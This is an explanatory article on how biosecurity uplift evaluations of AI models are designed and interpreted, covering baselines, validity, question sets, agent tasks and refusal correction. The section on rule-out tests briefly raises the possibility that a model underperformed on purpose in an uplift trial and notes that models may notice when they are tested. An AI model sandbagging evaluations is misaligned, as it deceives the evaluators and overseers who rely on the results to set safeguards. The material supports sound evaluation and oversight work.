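# Validity of biosecurity uplift evaluations of AI models across model versions

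## What a biosecurity uplift evaluation measures

Biosecurity is the work of keeping dangerous organisms and toxins from causing harm, whether by accident, theft or attack. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now matter to biosecurity because they can explain published biology, draft laboratory plans and suggest why an experiment failed. These abilities help students and vaccine developers, but might also help someone who wants to make a weapon. A biosecurity uplift evaluation tries to measure how much difference the model makes to such a person. AI companies, government institutes and outside research groups run these evaluations. Companies use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs, meaning trained refusals and outside filters that limit what users can get from it.

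### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with an AI model and what comparable people achieve without it. The condition without the model, often plain internet search, is the baseline. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) count only what a non-expert gains from the model over public tools (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). By that definition, a model can give a correct, detailed and alarming answer and still provide no uplift if the same person would have found the answer with a search engine. Red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely shows whether the model provides uplift. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that these exercises end once the harmful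 output appears, and that few of the reports include people working with conventional tools alone.

Write p₁ for the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ for the share who succeed at baseline. Uplift then has two common forms:

- difference = p₁ − p₀
- ratio = p₁ ÷ p₀

Whether uplift is measured as a difference in success rates or as a ratio can change which tasks a model appears to help with most. Suppose fifty people attempt two laboratory exercises with internet search, and fifty similar people attempt them with search and a model. On the routine exercise, 20 succeed without the model and 30 with it, a difference of 20 percentage points and a ratio of 1.5. On the hard exercise, 1 succeeds without the model and 4 with it, a difference of 6 points and a ratio of 4. The routine exercise therefore shows more uplift than the hard one by the difference, but less by the ratio.

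The ratio of 4 also depends on a single person's result. With two baseline successes instead of one, it would be 2, and with none it would be infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks. They treat an infinite value as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. That is sensible if unaided people cannot do the task, but a group of fifty could have no successes even if the true success rate were nearly 6%.

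If nobody can score above 100%, the ratio also has a ceiling of 1 ÷ p₀. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, encountered this limit in Anthropic's account of a trial with its AI model Claude Opus 4. The threshold for concern was five times a baseline of 25%, which would require a score of 125%, and the account did not give the range of the scale. Reporting both raw rates avoids most of these problems, because readers can then apply either formula.

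Uplift also depends on who is using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that a state programme may gain little in relative terms because it starts from a high level, but that this small gain could matter more in absolute terms than a large one for a lone amateur. A single uplift figure for a model hides these differences.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that OpenAI rarely used the term and, when it did, meant the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants in the comparison. The same guidelines prefer the neutral "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes an improvement. The objection is fair, since a confident wrong answer can leave people worse off, making the effect negative.

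### Knowledge, assistance and risk

Discussions of these results tend to conflate three claims. The knowledge claim is that the model correctly answers questions about risky biology. The assistance claim is that people with the model make more progress than comparable people without it. The risk claim is that this help makes serious harm more likely.

The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues shows that how much a model knows can differ from how much it helps people. People with a little training in the relevant science wrote attack plans on paper, some with public tools and some with a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. In all four domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), plans written with the model sometimes received ratings for instruction quality equal to an expert teacher's. The study confirmed a material improvement over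 public tools only in the radiological domain, so judging by instruction quality alone would have produced worrying results in three additional domains.

A model's knowledge helps a user only if several assumptions hold. The user has to ask the right questions and recognise a good answer, the safeguards have to let the answer through, and the baseline has to lack an equally good route to the same information. The baseline can lack such a route even when the pieces of information are available elsewhere. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biological tests for AI models, told Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that getting a ready synthesis is starkly different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. If the task is physical, the user also has to carry out the instructions skilfully. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence gives the example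 of someone who has never used a pipette and so mismeasures tiny volumes or contaminates the tip, however good the advice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for gains at the bench, to distinguish them from gains in knowledge.

Assistance leads to risk only if further assumptions hold, most of them about the world outside the model. People who want to cause harm must resemble the study's participants. The tested task must represent a step that holds such people back, and they must be able to complete the remaining steps, including getting materials and equipment and releasing the agent. The Aum Shinrikyo cult would have succeeded in a study that tested only production, because it made sarin, a chemical weapon. It killed 14 people with the sarin in Tokyo in 1995, but the toll could have been far higher had its members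 known how to release it well.

People disagree about how much skill matters to the risk of a biological attack. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern US history. So plenty of people have the skill, and almost none of them attack anyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that most people with the motive lack the skill, and that a capable model could supply it. The disagreement depends on how many people have the motive and lack only the skill, which no uplift evaluation measures.

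Evidence of uplift weakens as evaluations move from information toward a complete weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on a virology troubleshooting test where experts score about 22%. It describes uplift in information as large and already saturated, uplift in biological design as substantial, and uplift across the whole chain from idea to weapon as low, uncertain and not steadily rising from model to model.

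### What a model version consists of

A product name such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT" refers to many systems. For testing purposes, a model version is one fixed combination of weights (the numbers that training produces), safeguards, tools and settings. Changing any of these creates a new version, and earlier test results may not apply to it.

| Part | What it covers | Changes that can make an old result wrong |
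|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The long first stage of training on text and other data, which supplies most of the model's knowledge | A new base model; newer or more specialised data |
| Later training | Training that turns the raw model into an assistant, improves its reasoning and teaches it to refuse | Release of a later checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) than the one under test; fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set |
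| Safeguards | Trained refusals and filters outside the model | Looser or stricter filters; a new way for users to get round them |
| Tools | Web search, code, biological design software, and programs that let the model work through many steps | Access to a new tool, or a better program for using the old ones |
| Settings | Standing instructions to the model, computation per answer, number of attempts | Different instructions; more computation or more attempts |

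Safety instructions can change a model's behavior even when its weights stay the same. When Anthropic tested its model Mythos 5.1 through its public chat site, the site's safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Safeguards can matter even more. In the system card for Mythos 5, the report it published with the model in June 2026, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That judgment applies to a different version from the one most customers use.

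Testing a model with its safeguards removed can understate its capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, mentions cases where the version with safeguards scored higher, possibly because the extra training that removes refusals also damages ability. Under the standard, developers should state which versions they tested, which safeguards were active and, if the tested version differs from the released one, how large the gap in capability is.

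A developer can also update a model without the evaluator's knowledge. *Principles and Guidelines* lists this as a threat to trials in which participants use the model over the internet, because people in the same group may then work with different systems. Even if the model stays the same, a result can become outdated because the baseline changes as search engines improve and people become more practised with AI.

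### Three kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion drawn from it. The validity of an uplift result depends on whether the test measures the ability it is meant to measure, whether the result holds outside the test, and whether it still holds later.

The first of these is called construct validity. A study meant to measure whether people can plan an experiment might instead reward long, fluent text, which language models produce easily. Participants using the model would then score higher without planning any better. Careful randomisation does not fix this. *Principles and Guidelines* calls a well-identified effect on a badly chosen measure "a credible answer to the wrong question".

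External validity is the extent to which a test's results hold outside the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a model that answers 60% of a question set correctly should do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real tasks are not drawn from any such set. The gap is wider than usual in biosecurity because evaluators cannot ethically ask participants to make a weapon. They instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless exercises that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest relying on a proxy only if it predicts performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25, meaning that it accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results. This is a modest bar because it can leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and evaluators must still judge how far the results apply to the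 dangerous task.

Validity over time usually counts as part of external validity, but it needs separate attention with language models because a large human study takes months to plan, run and analyse, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The findings may still be valid for the old version, but whether they support a decision about the new one depends on what changed and what the decision is.

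According to *Principles and Guidelines*, a sound uplift claim should fit into a sentence that names the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison condition and the period of study. The claim "The model gives no meaningful uplift" omits nearly all of these details.

### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Evaluators rarely measure the dangerous ability itself, so they have to infer it from scores on things that are easier to measure. In a rule-out test, failure counts as evidence that a dangerous capability is absent. This works if nearly every dangerous model would pass, because a model that fails is then probably not dangerous. In a rule-in test, success counts as evidence that the capability is present, which works if hardly any harmless model would pass.

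McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer with a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science and engineering undergraduates score 60%. Before running the test, the developer declares that a score below 60% will be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, since the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more will be weak evidence for the ability and a reason to test further. An easy test can therefore help rule out an ability but does little to establish it. Ho and Berg reached the same view of the biology question sets that developers actually use, treating low scores as a good sign and high scores as "highly ambiguous".

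A model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only under certain conditions. *Declare and Justify* (2024) states the main one, which is that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task. Otherwise, a model that fails the test might still manage the dangerous task by another route. The evaluators must also have drawn out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends fine-tuning the model on the proxy task to see whether a hidden ability surfaces. Elicitation is harder with recent models because some appear to notice when they are being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises the possibility that a dip in one uplift trial with Claude Opus 4.6 occurred because the model underperformed, not because it was less capable.

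As models improve, they pass the easy tests and evaluators have to write harder ones. Planned Obsolescence described this pattern before 2025. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, found that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. On a harder set, the best models matched doctoral students who had an hour per question and internet access. FutureHouse, an AI research organisation, then found that models were much worse than doctoral-level researchers at finding faults in laboratory protocols, a result that could still reassure a developer at the time. By June 2025 Ho and Berg counted FutureHouse's test collection as largely saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to distinguish strong models.

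In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution, because the model's better scores meant the company could no longer rule out that it was dangerous in the hands of people with a basic technical education. With Mythos 5, the company treated the model as able to help with known weapons and considered whether it could help with novel ones. It judged that the model fell short of this, but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. The tests now have to show whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains, and this is far harder to test than textbook knowledge.

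Planned Obsolescence proposed working backwards from a test that would convince sceptics: a trial in which amateurs, each with $50,000 and perhaps three months, try to produce a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI and half with the internet alone. Published trials have been more limited. Even the ideal trial would leave open what success rate justifies drastic action. Planned Obsolescence asks whether 5% of participants succeeding would be enough, or whether it would take 50%.

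### Who acts on the results

Developers are the first to act on the results of these evaluations, which they use to decide whether to release a model, hold it back or restrict it. Many have published policies that tie stricter safeguards to capability thresholds. Developers also use the results to compare models. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

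Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, run their own tests. Ho and Berg see a reason to trust outside testers more than companies, because a company that finds a dangerous capability in its model creates extra work and delay for itself. But outside testers often lack early access to new models, so their results can arrive after the release decision.

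Regulators mostly depend on evidence that others produce. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes dangerous-capability testing, and McCaslin and colleagues wrote their reporting standard partly so that officials and other outsiders could judge such tests from published reports. They consider this most pressing for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because a developer often cannot reverse the release if a later test gives a worse result.

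## Choosing the baseline

An uplift study compares people using the model with a baseline that the evaluator chooses. The main options are people using only internet search, trained experts working unaided, people using an earlier model, and people using models that anyone can already download. Each suits a different decision, and changing the baseline can make a worrying result look reassuring even if the performance of the model's users hasn't changed.

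### One result against four baselines

In a hypothetical evaluation, 100 people with little training in biology use a new model and internet search to try to plan a harmless laboratory experiment, and 40 produce a workable plan. The developer gives the same task to four comparison groups of 100 people each.

| Comparison group | Successes out of 100 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar people with search alone | 20 | +20 points | 2.0 |
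| Similar people with search and a free open-weight model | 36 | +4 points | 1.1 |
| Similar people with search and the developer's previous model | 40 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Trained biologists with search alone | 50 | −10 points | 0.8 |

The developer could truthfully announce that the model doubles novices' success, that it adds little to what free models offer, or that it offers no more than its predecessor. The last row shows that the model has not brought novices up to the level of trained biologists, but it does not strictly measure uplift, because biologists and novices are not comparable.

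Small differences also require much larger studies. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting the gap between 20% and 40%, the developer needs about 80 people in each group, but for the gap between 36% and 40% it needs about 2,300. With 100 per group, the four-point gain could easily be due to chance. The zero in the third row is just as uncertain, since the true difference could plausibly be as large as 14 points in either direction.

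### Internet search alone

A comparison with internet search measures what AI adds to the tools an ordinary person had before chatbots. It suits the question of whether AI lets people do a task they could not do before.

The gain from language models over search alone can be large. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices questions from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that come up in virology laboratories. Novices scored 5.1% with search alone and 27.7% with language models.

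That fivefold gap measures the effect of access to the leading models of mid-2025 as a group rather than to any one model, because participants could use models from several companies and check them against each other. A developer that tests only its own model similarly can't tell how much of the gain is specific to that model, because a competitor's model might have provided much of the same gain.

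A baseline that allows only search also excludes help from other people. An attacker could ask a knowledgeable acquaintance or post an innocent-looking question on a forum. If the control group isn't allowed to do either, its results will understate what people can manage without AI.

### Trained experts

An expert baseline shows whether a model, or a novice using one, performs at a level that used to take years of training. McCaslin and colleagues consider it the most informative comparison for many chemical and biological tests, partly because human ability changes more slowly than the latest models do.

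SecureBio's virology test, which has 322 questions, is the best-known example. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts answered portions of it and averaged about 22%. Each expert had 15 to 30 minutes for a question they had not seen before and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

The low average partly reflects strict marking. Each question has between four and ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects exactly the true ones. Someone guessing at random would be right about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten. An expert who judges nine out of ten statements correctly gets no credit, so a score of 22% does not mean virologists know only a fifth of their subject.

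Because the experts answered only portions of the test, their scores also depend on which questions they received. To compare them fairly with the model, evaluators score the model on the same questions as each expert and count how many experts it beats. A model in the 90th percentile has outscored 90% of the experts. With three dozen experts, outscoring one more raises the model's percentile by almost three points.

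A model in the 100th percentile has beaten everyone in the sample, but the percentile does not show by how much, or how experts outside the sample would have done. The sample can also include people who answered very few questions. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and placed it in the 100th percentile on World Class Biology, a test of rare expert knowledge. The model outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

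Individual experts are also easier to beat than the teams in which scientists usually work. The Hindustan Times describes the latest models' scores of 55% to 61% on the virology test as on a par with teams of top virologists. A model that beats every individual expert may therefore only match a good laboratory group.

Comparisons between novices and experts can also be unequal in the time each group is given. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models beat experts on the virology test by 27.7% to 22.2%, but the novices could spend up to 90 minutes on a question, at least three times as long as the experts. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the experts scored higher, by 32.5% to 25.3%, despite having less time.

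An expert baseline can also be too low because the experts had little chance to show their ability, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. This may have happened with ABC-Bench, a set of three computer tasks that combine biology with programming. For the baseline, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least one year of molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They could spend up to five hours on each task and earned $200 for each one they finished. They worked 175 hours in total, and between 9 and 13 of them provided usable scores on each task.

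On a scale from 0 to 1, the 12 experts averaged 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 on the three tasks. Percentiles can be misleading with so few people, as the first task, designing DNA fragments, shows. Two open-weight models scored 0.76 and 0.75 on it, but the first was in the 92nd percentile and the second in the 58th, because four experts scored between them. The published averages and percentiles together imply that one other expert had full marks and the remaining seven scored close to zero. The median expert therefore scored close to zero on this task, and every model beat that score.

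Liu and colleagues suspect the task format lowered the experts' scores. Biologists would normally do this work with a dedicated design program or by hand, but the task required them to write code. The experts' pay depended on reasonable effort rather than on their scores, and they received no feedback on early tasks that might have helped them with later ones. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that people disagree about who counts as an expert, and that other groups would score differently.

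Readers can spot problems with a baseline only if developers describe it. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how evaluators recruited them. They also ask how much time participants had, what resources they could use, what motivated them, and how their test differed from the model's.

Many evaluations have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, or standard test sets, for language models, and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline. The review covered benchmarks on all subjects from 2018 to 2024, so the share among biosecurity tests may differ.

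Developers can sometimes reasonably omit a human baseline. A human trial may be illegal or too expensive, or weaker models may already score far above experts, in which case beating experts reveals little about a new model. In these cases, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to explain the omission and give readers another reference point, such as a more capable model's score or a danger level set by a panel of specialists.

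### An earlier model

Comparing a model with its predecessor shows what the new release changes. It is also easy to do, because the developer can run both models on the same questions without recruiting participants. If the developer has chosen safeguards for the old model and the new one is no more capable, the same safeguards may be enough.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss gains that build up over several releases. Suppose novices' success rate rises from 20% to 25%, 30%, 35% and 40% over four releases. Each release adds only five points, so a policy that requires stricter safeguards after a ten-point gain would never trigger them, even though the success rate has doubled. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect. A developer can guard against it by also comparing each new model with a fixed early model or with search alone.

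The comparison also carries over any mistakes in the earlier evaluation. If the developer underestimated the old model's risk, a finding of "no additional risk" repeats the error for the new one.

### Models already freely available

A new model adds little to what an attacker can do if the attacker can already download an equally helpful model for free. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls the added risk "marginal risk" and describes it as minimal when a new open-weight model only offers capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It finds that most current evaluations do not systematically compare new models with what is already available.

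Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI compared it with closed models and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight than usual to how gpt-oss would change malicious capabilities relative to existing technology, because it could do little to intervene after release. OpenAI tested the three open-weight models without the further training for misuse that a determined attacker might give them, so the baseline may have been too low.

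The larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Other leading open-weight models performed comparably, but OpenAI concluded that the release could add biological risk.

An open-weight baseline matters for closed models too. A closed model with effective safeguards may offer an attacker less than a weaker open-weight model that answers every question. To find out, an evaluator has to compare the open-weight model with the version that customers use, not with a version whose safeguards the developer has removed for testing.

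The main danger of using a free model as the baseline is that it may itself pose a serious risk. A new model that equals it would then show no uplift, and each developer could justify a release by pointing to the previous one. Free models can also be hard to use. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers or a hosting service, so a chatbot with a simple website might help more people even if it scored the same.

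The comparison also provides little evidence about what happens after release, when users may modify an open-weight model or improve its tools. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### How baselines drift

A baseline can change while the model stays the same. Internet search used to return a list of links, but search engines now often put an AI-written answer above them. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out its AI summaries. Their baseline resembles how people searched a few years ago more than how they search now. Participants in two studies with an "internet-only" baseline can therefore have had very different help.

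Open-weight models are also improving. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts them less than a year behind the leading closed models and finds that the gap has shrunk. If the same holds for biology, a closed model's advantage over open-weight models will last about a year at most.

People are getting better at using chatbots, but the effect on measured uplift depends on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who used them, so users still have much to gain from practice. Practice increases uplift over a baseline group with no AI, because it helps only the people using the model. A baseline group with a free chatbot also improves with practice, which may shrink the new model's advantage.

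In the invented example, 40 of 100 people succeeded with the new model and 20 with search alone. Suppose the evaluator repeats the study two years later, and 40 people again succeed with the same model. Search pages now include AI answers, so 30 people succeed with search alone. The best free model is also tested, and 40 people succeed with it. The original model's uplift over search has fallen from 20 points to 10, and its uplift over the free model is zero.

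The world has not become safer in those two years, because 40 in 100 people can still do the task with the model and more can now do it without. The lower uplift supports the argument that restricting this one model would achieve less than before, but not the claim that the task is still hard for novices. Evaluators can distinguish the two claims by giving the date of the baseline and reporting the raw success rates. If they have the resources for two comparison groups, one can use search without AI, as in earlier studies, and the other can use whatever people ordinarily use at the time.

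### Novices or experts

Evaluators also disagree about whose uplift to measure. The choice affects the baseline, since a novice with a search engine starts from a much lower level than a virologist with a laboratory and colleagues.

The best argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. The number of additional people able to carry out an attack is roughly

N × m × Δ

where N is the size of the group, m is the share who want to cause mass harm, and Δ is the uplift as a difference in success rates. Suppose that one person in a million has the motive. A population of 300 million would then contain 300 such people, while 200,000 people with biology doctorates would contain 0.2 on average. If a model raises the novices' chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, it adds 0.3 capable attackers. Raising the experts' chance by 50 points adds just 0.1.

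Novices are also easier to study than experts. People who have never worked in a laboratory start from a similar level, so random assignment tends to produce evenly matched groups. Experts may have three years of experience or twenty, and in a small study that variation could hide the effect of the model.

One argument for studying experts is that they are better able to use a model's help. Active Site, a non-profit that ran a laboratory trial with novices, points out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that experts can ask precise questions, recognise wrong answers and fit good suggestions into their work. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the history of bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help will not know when its advice is bad. In the same article, Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience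 suggested that people with advanced degrees in biology may be more likely to benefit from AI.

If experts benefit first, measuring their uplift also gives an earlier warning. By the time novices can complete a difficult task with a model, people with partial training may have used similar models for years to fill gaps in their knowledge. Past attackers have often had such training. Aum Shinrikyo's members included trained scientists, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory.

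Safeguards may also protect better against novices than against experienced people. Pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 tended to withhold practical details but discuss concepts and research directions. SecureBio judged that withholding the details probably limits uplift for novices, but that the discussion could still help experienced people identify obstacles and plan their work.

The evidence so far does not settle the dispute. Active Site found no significant gain among novices in the laboratory. Anthropic found that experts with its models worked much faster and wrote better protocols than experts with only the internet, but Hindustan Times reports that every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail. Joe Torres, a researcher on the Active Site trial, told the newspaper that the field still lacks good data on whether AI most helps experienced laboratory workers or people who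 are especially skilled at using AI. Many of these skilled AI users may have little biology training, so sorting participants only into novices and experts could miss them as a group.

The calculation above also assumes that experts are no more likely than other people to want to cause mass harm. If they were five times as likely, the model would add 0.5 capable attackers among them, more than the 0.3 among novices. Even if novices matter most, a trial may be unable to detect their uplift, because finding a rise from almost zero to 0.1% would take thousands of participants in each group. People with some training are more likely to show a measurable effect in a study of realistic size, so they are a sensible group to test first, even for an evaluator who worries mainly about novices.

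## Question sets and agent tasks

Most biosecurity evaluations begin by testing the model without human participants. The model answers questions or completes tasks on a computer, and a program or a grader scores the results. These tests show what knowledge and skill the model could offer a user, but they do not measure uplift. Developers rely heavily on them. In June 2025 Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

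### Multiple-response questions

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), whose questions often include an image, gives credit for a question only if the model judges every statement in it correctly. Scores are therefore much lower than the share of statements the model judges correctly. For example, a model that is right about each statement 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get full credit on 59% of five-statement questions and 35% of ten-statement questions.

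SecureBio modeled two text-only tests on the virology test. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques that a panel of experts considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work on pathogens that experts considered especially open to misuse. A high HPCT score relates more directly to misuse than a high MBCT score, which could just mean that a model is good at assisting with ordinary research.

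The content of the questions matters as much as how evaluators mark the answers. Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative about risk than two other common question sets. The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 1,273 multiple-choice questions, many of which resemble a science quiz. ProtocolQA, part of FutureHouse's LAB-Bench collection, tests whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear how a good score relates to the help a model would give.

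Even the virology test covers only part of what a chatbot does for its users. Bryce Cai of SecureBio notes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025) that the test measures only single-turn conversations. A person in a laboratory could ask follow-up questions and report what happened after trying the first suggestion. That person might also describe the problem badly, whereas the test always supplies the necessary information.

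### Open answers and rubrics

World Class Biology (WCB), SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge, has 96 open-ended questions. A grader compares the model's written answer with a rubric that lists points a good answer must contain and points it must not contain. The forbidden points matter because a language model can easily write a long answer that mentions every plausible possibility.

Open-ended questions prevent a model from guessing from a list, but they make the result depend on the grader. Two graders may disagree about whether a vague sentence covers a required point. If another language model does the grading, its errors affect the score. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer tasks in which a program can check the model's finished product, and recommend human scoring only when neither a program nor a reliable model can score the work.

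An evaluator can also set the same questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The American research organisation RAND did this when it tested whether models could choose the right biological software for a job. A model that succeeds only on the multiple-choice version may recognise the name of a suitable tool but be unable to suggest one unprompted.

### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model works through many steps with software tools instead of answering in one go. In one of the three tasks in ABC-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, the model writes a program that directs a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The model receives instructions, a description of the equipment, web search, a place to run code and a simulator of the robot. It can write a draft, run it in the simulator, read the error messages and try again. Automatic checks then test whether the submitted program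 runs and handles the liquids correctly.

The score is the average over ten runs, with partial credit for each requirement that the model meets, so a score of 0.9 is hard to interpret. The model may have produced a perfect program nine times and failed completely once, or it may have missed one requirement in every run and never produced a working program. Readers need the share of fully successful runs as well as the average.

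Liu and colleagues also tested whether success in simulation carried over to the laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a real robot, which assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. A person loaded each program onto the robot and sent any error messages back to the model until the program ran. The model did better than in the simulated task, where it did not always check its own work. The result confirms that the model's programs can work with this human help.

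*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* tests whether a language model can use biological AI models (BAIMs), such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 3, to redesign a protein. It has one planning task and eight tasks on individual steps, such as finding a protein's structure, choosing a design tool and picking the best candidates. A language model grades the plan against a rubric, and most of the other tasks have reference answers. Three of the first six models tested refused everything. The other three could often find information and name suitable tools, but were inconsistent at planning and at applying biological knowledge while using the tools.

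A model can score well on each step of a workflow and still fail to complete the whole. If it succeeds at each of nine steps 90% of the time, and its failures are independent, it completes all nine only 39% of the time. A model that notices its mistakes and repeats failed steps would do better, but measuring how much better requires a test that runs the workflow from start to finish.

### The assessment of GPT-5.5

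SecureBio ran all of these tests on two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it could access from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the external filters that normally block hazardous biological requests, but the checkpoints could still refuse them.

SecureBio ran the four question sets on the newer checkpoint, using the "xhigh" reasoning setting, and averaged at least ten runs.

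| Test | Score | Refused | Models with a higher refusal-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (VCT) | 52.0% ± 0.3 | 0% | None |
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 56.2% ± 0.5 | 0% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over half the test |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 64.7% ± 0.2 | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
| World Class Biology (WCB) | 53.2% ± 0.6 | 4.9% | GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2% ± 3.8), GPT-5.4 (57.2% ± 1.0) and GPT-5.2 (56.2% ± 0.8), which each refused about 16% |

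The checkpoint ranked in the 100th percentile of experts on every question set. On the virology test, only Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached that level before. Earlier OpenAI models had reached it on the other three tests, so the percentile could no longer show improvement on those.

The error margins understate the uncertainty about the model's knowledge. They are small because SecureBio asked every question many times, and they mainly reflect variation between runs, not uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the 322 virology questions are a sample of all the questions SecureBio might have written, that choice adds a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. For the 96 questions in WCB, it could add about 5 points. Much of this uncertainty cancels out when two models answer the same questions, but it matters more if a reader takes 52% as a measure of how well the model knows virology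 in general.

On ABC-Bench, the checkpoint matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks and outperformed the median expert, but set no records. It reasoned well about biology but sometimes lost marks through simple mistakes, such as wrongly indented code. It fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at the task on DNA synthesis screening.

ABLE was even less conclusive, although SecureBio ran each task at least 20 times. The checkpoint refused often on most of the nine tasks, and every run of the planning task contained a refusal. When it did attempt a task, it performed about as well as other leading models, but SecureBio considered the remaining runs too few for firm conclusions.

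Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also spent about 22 hours in conversation with the two checkpoints. One asked the newer checkpoint to plan experiments from a given set of samples, and its proposals largely matched a study that was finished but not yet published. The same checkpoint also misread a published paper and kept defending its mistake until the expert pointed it out. Fixed questions with short answers would probably have missed both behaviours. But the conversations produced no score to compare with a later version. SecureBio also did not systematically test whether determined users could get round the refusals, so its assessment supports conclusions about capability better than conclusions about safeguards.

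### Correcting for refusals

A model that refuses a question may or may not know the answer. An evaluator can count the refusal as a wrong answer or leave the question out. For a test with n questions, r refusals and k correct answers:

- raw score = k ÷ n
- refusal-corrected score = k ÷ (n − r)
- possible range = k ÷ n to (k + r) ÷ n

The range runs from the score with every refused question counted as wrong to the score with all of them counted as correct.

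Suppose a developer gives 200 questions to two versions of a model. The newer version has had more safety training and refuses more often.

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10 | 80 |
| Answered | 190 | 120 |
| Correct | 95 | 72 |
| Raw score | 47.5% | 36% |
| Refusal-corrected score | 50% | 60% |
| Possible range | 47.5% to 52.5% | 36% to 76% |

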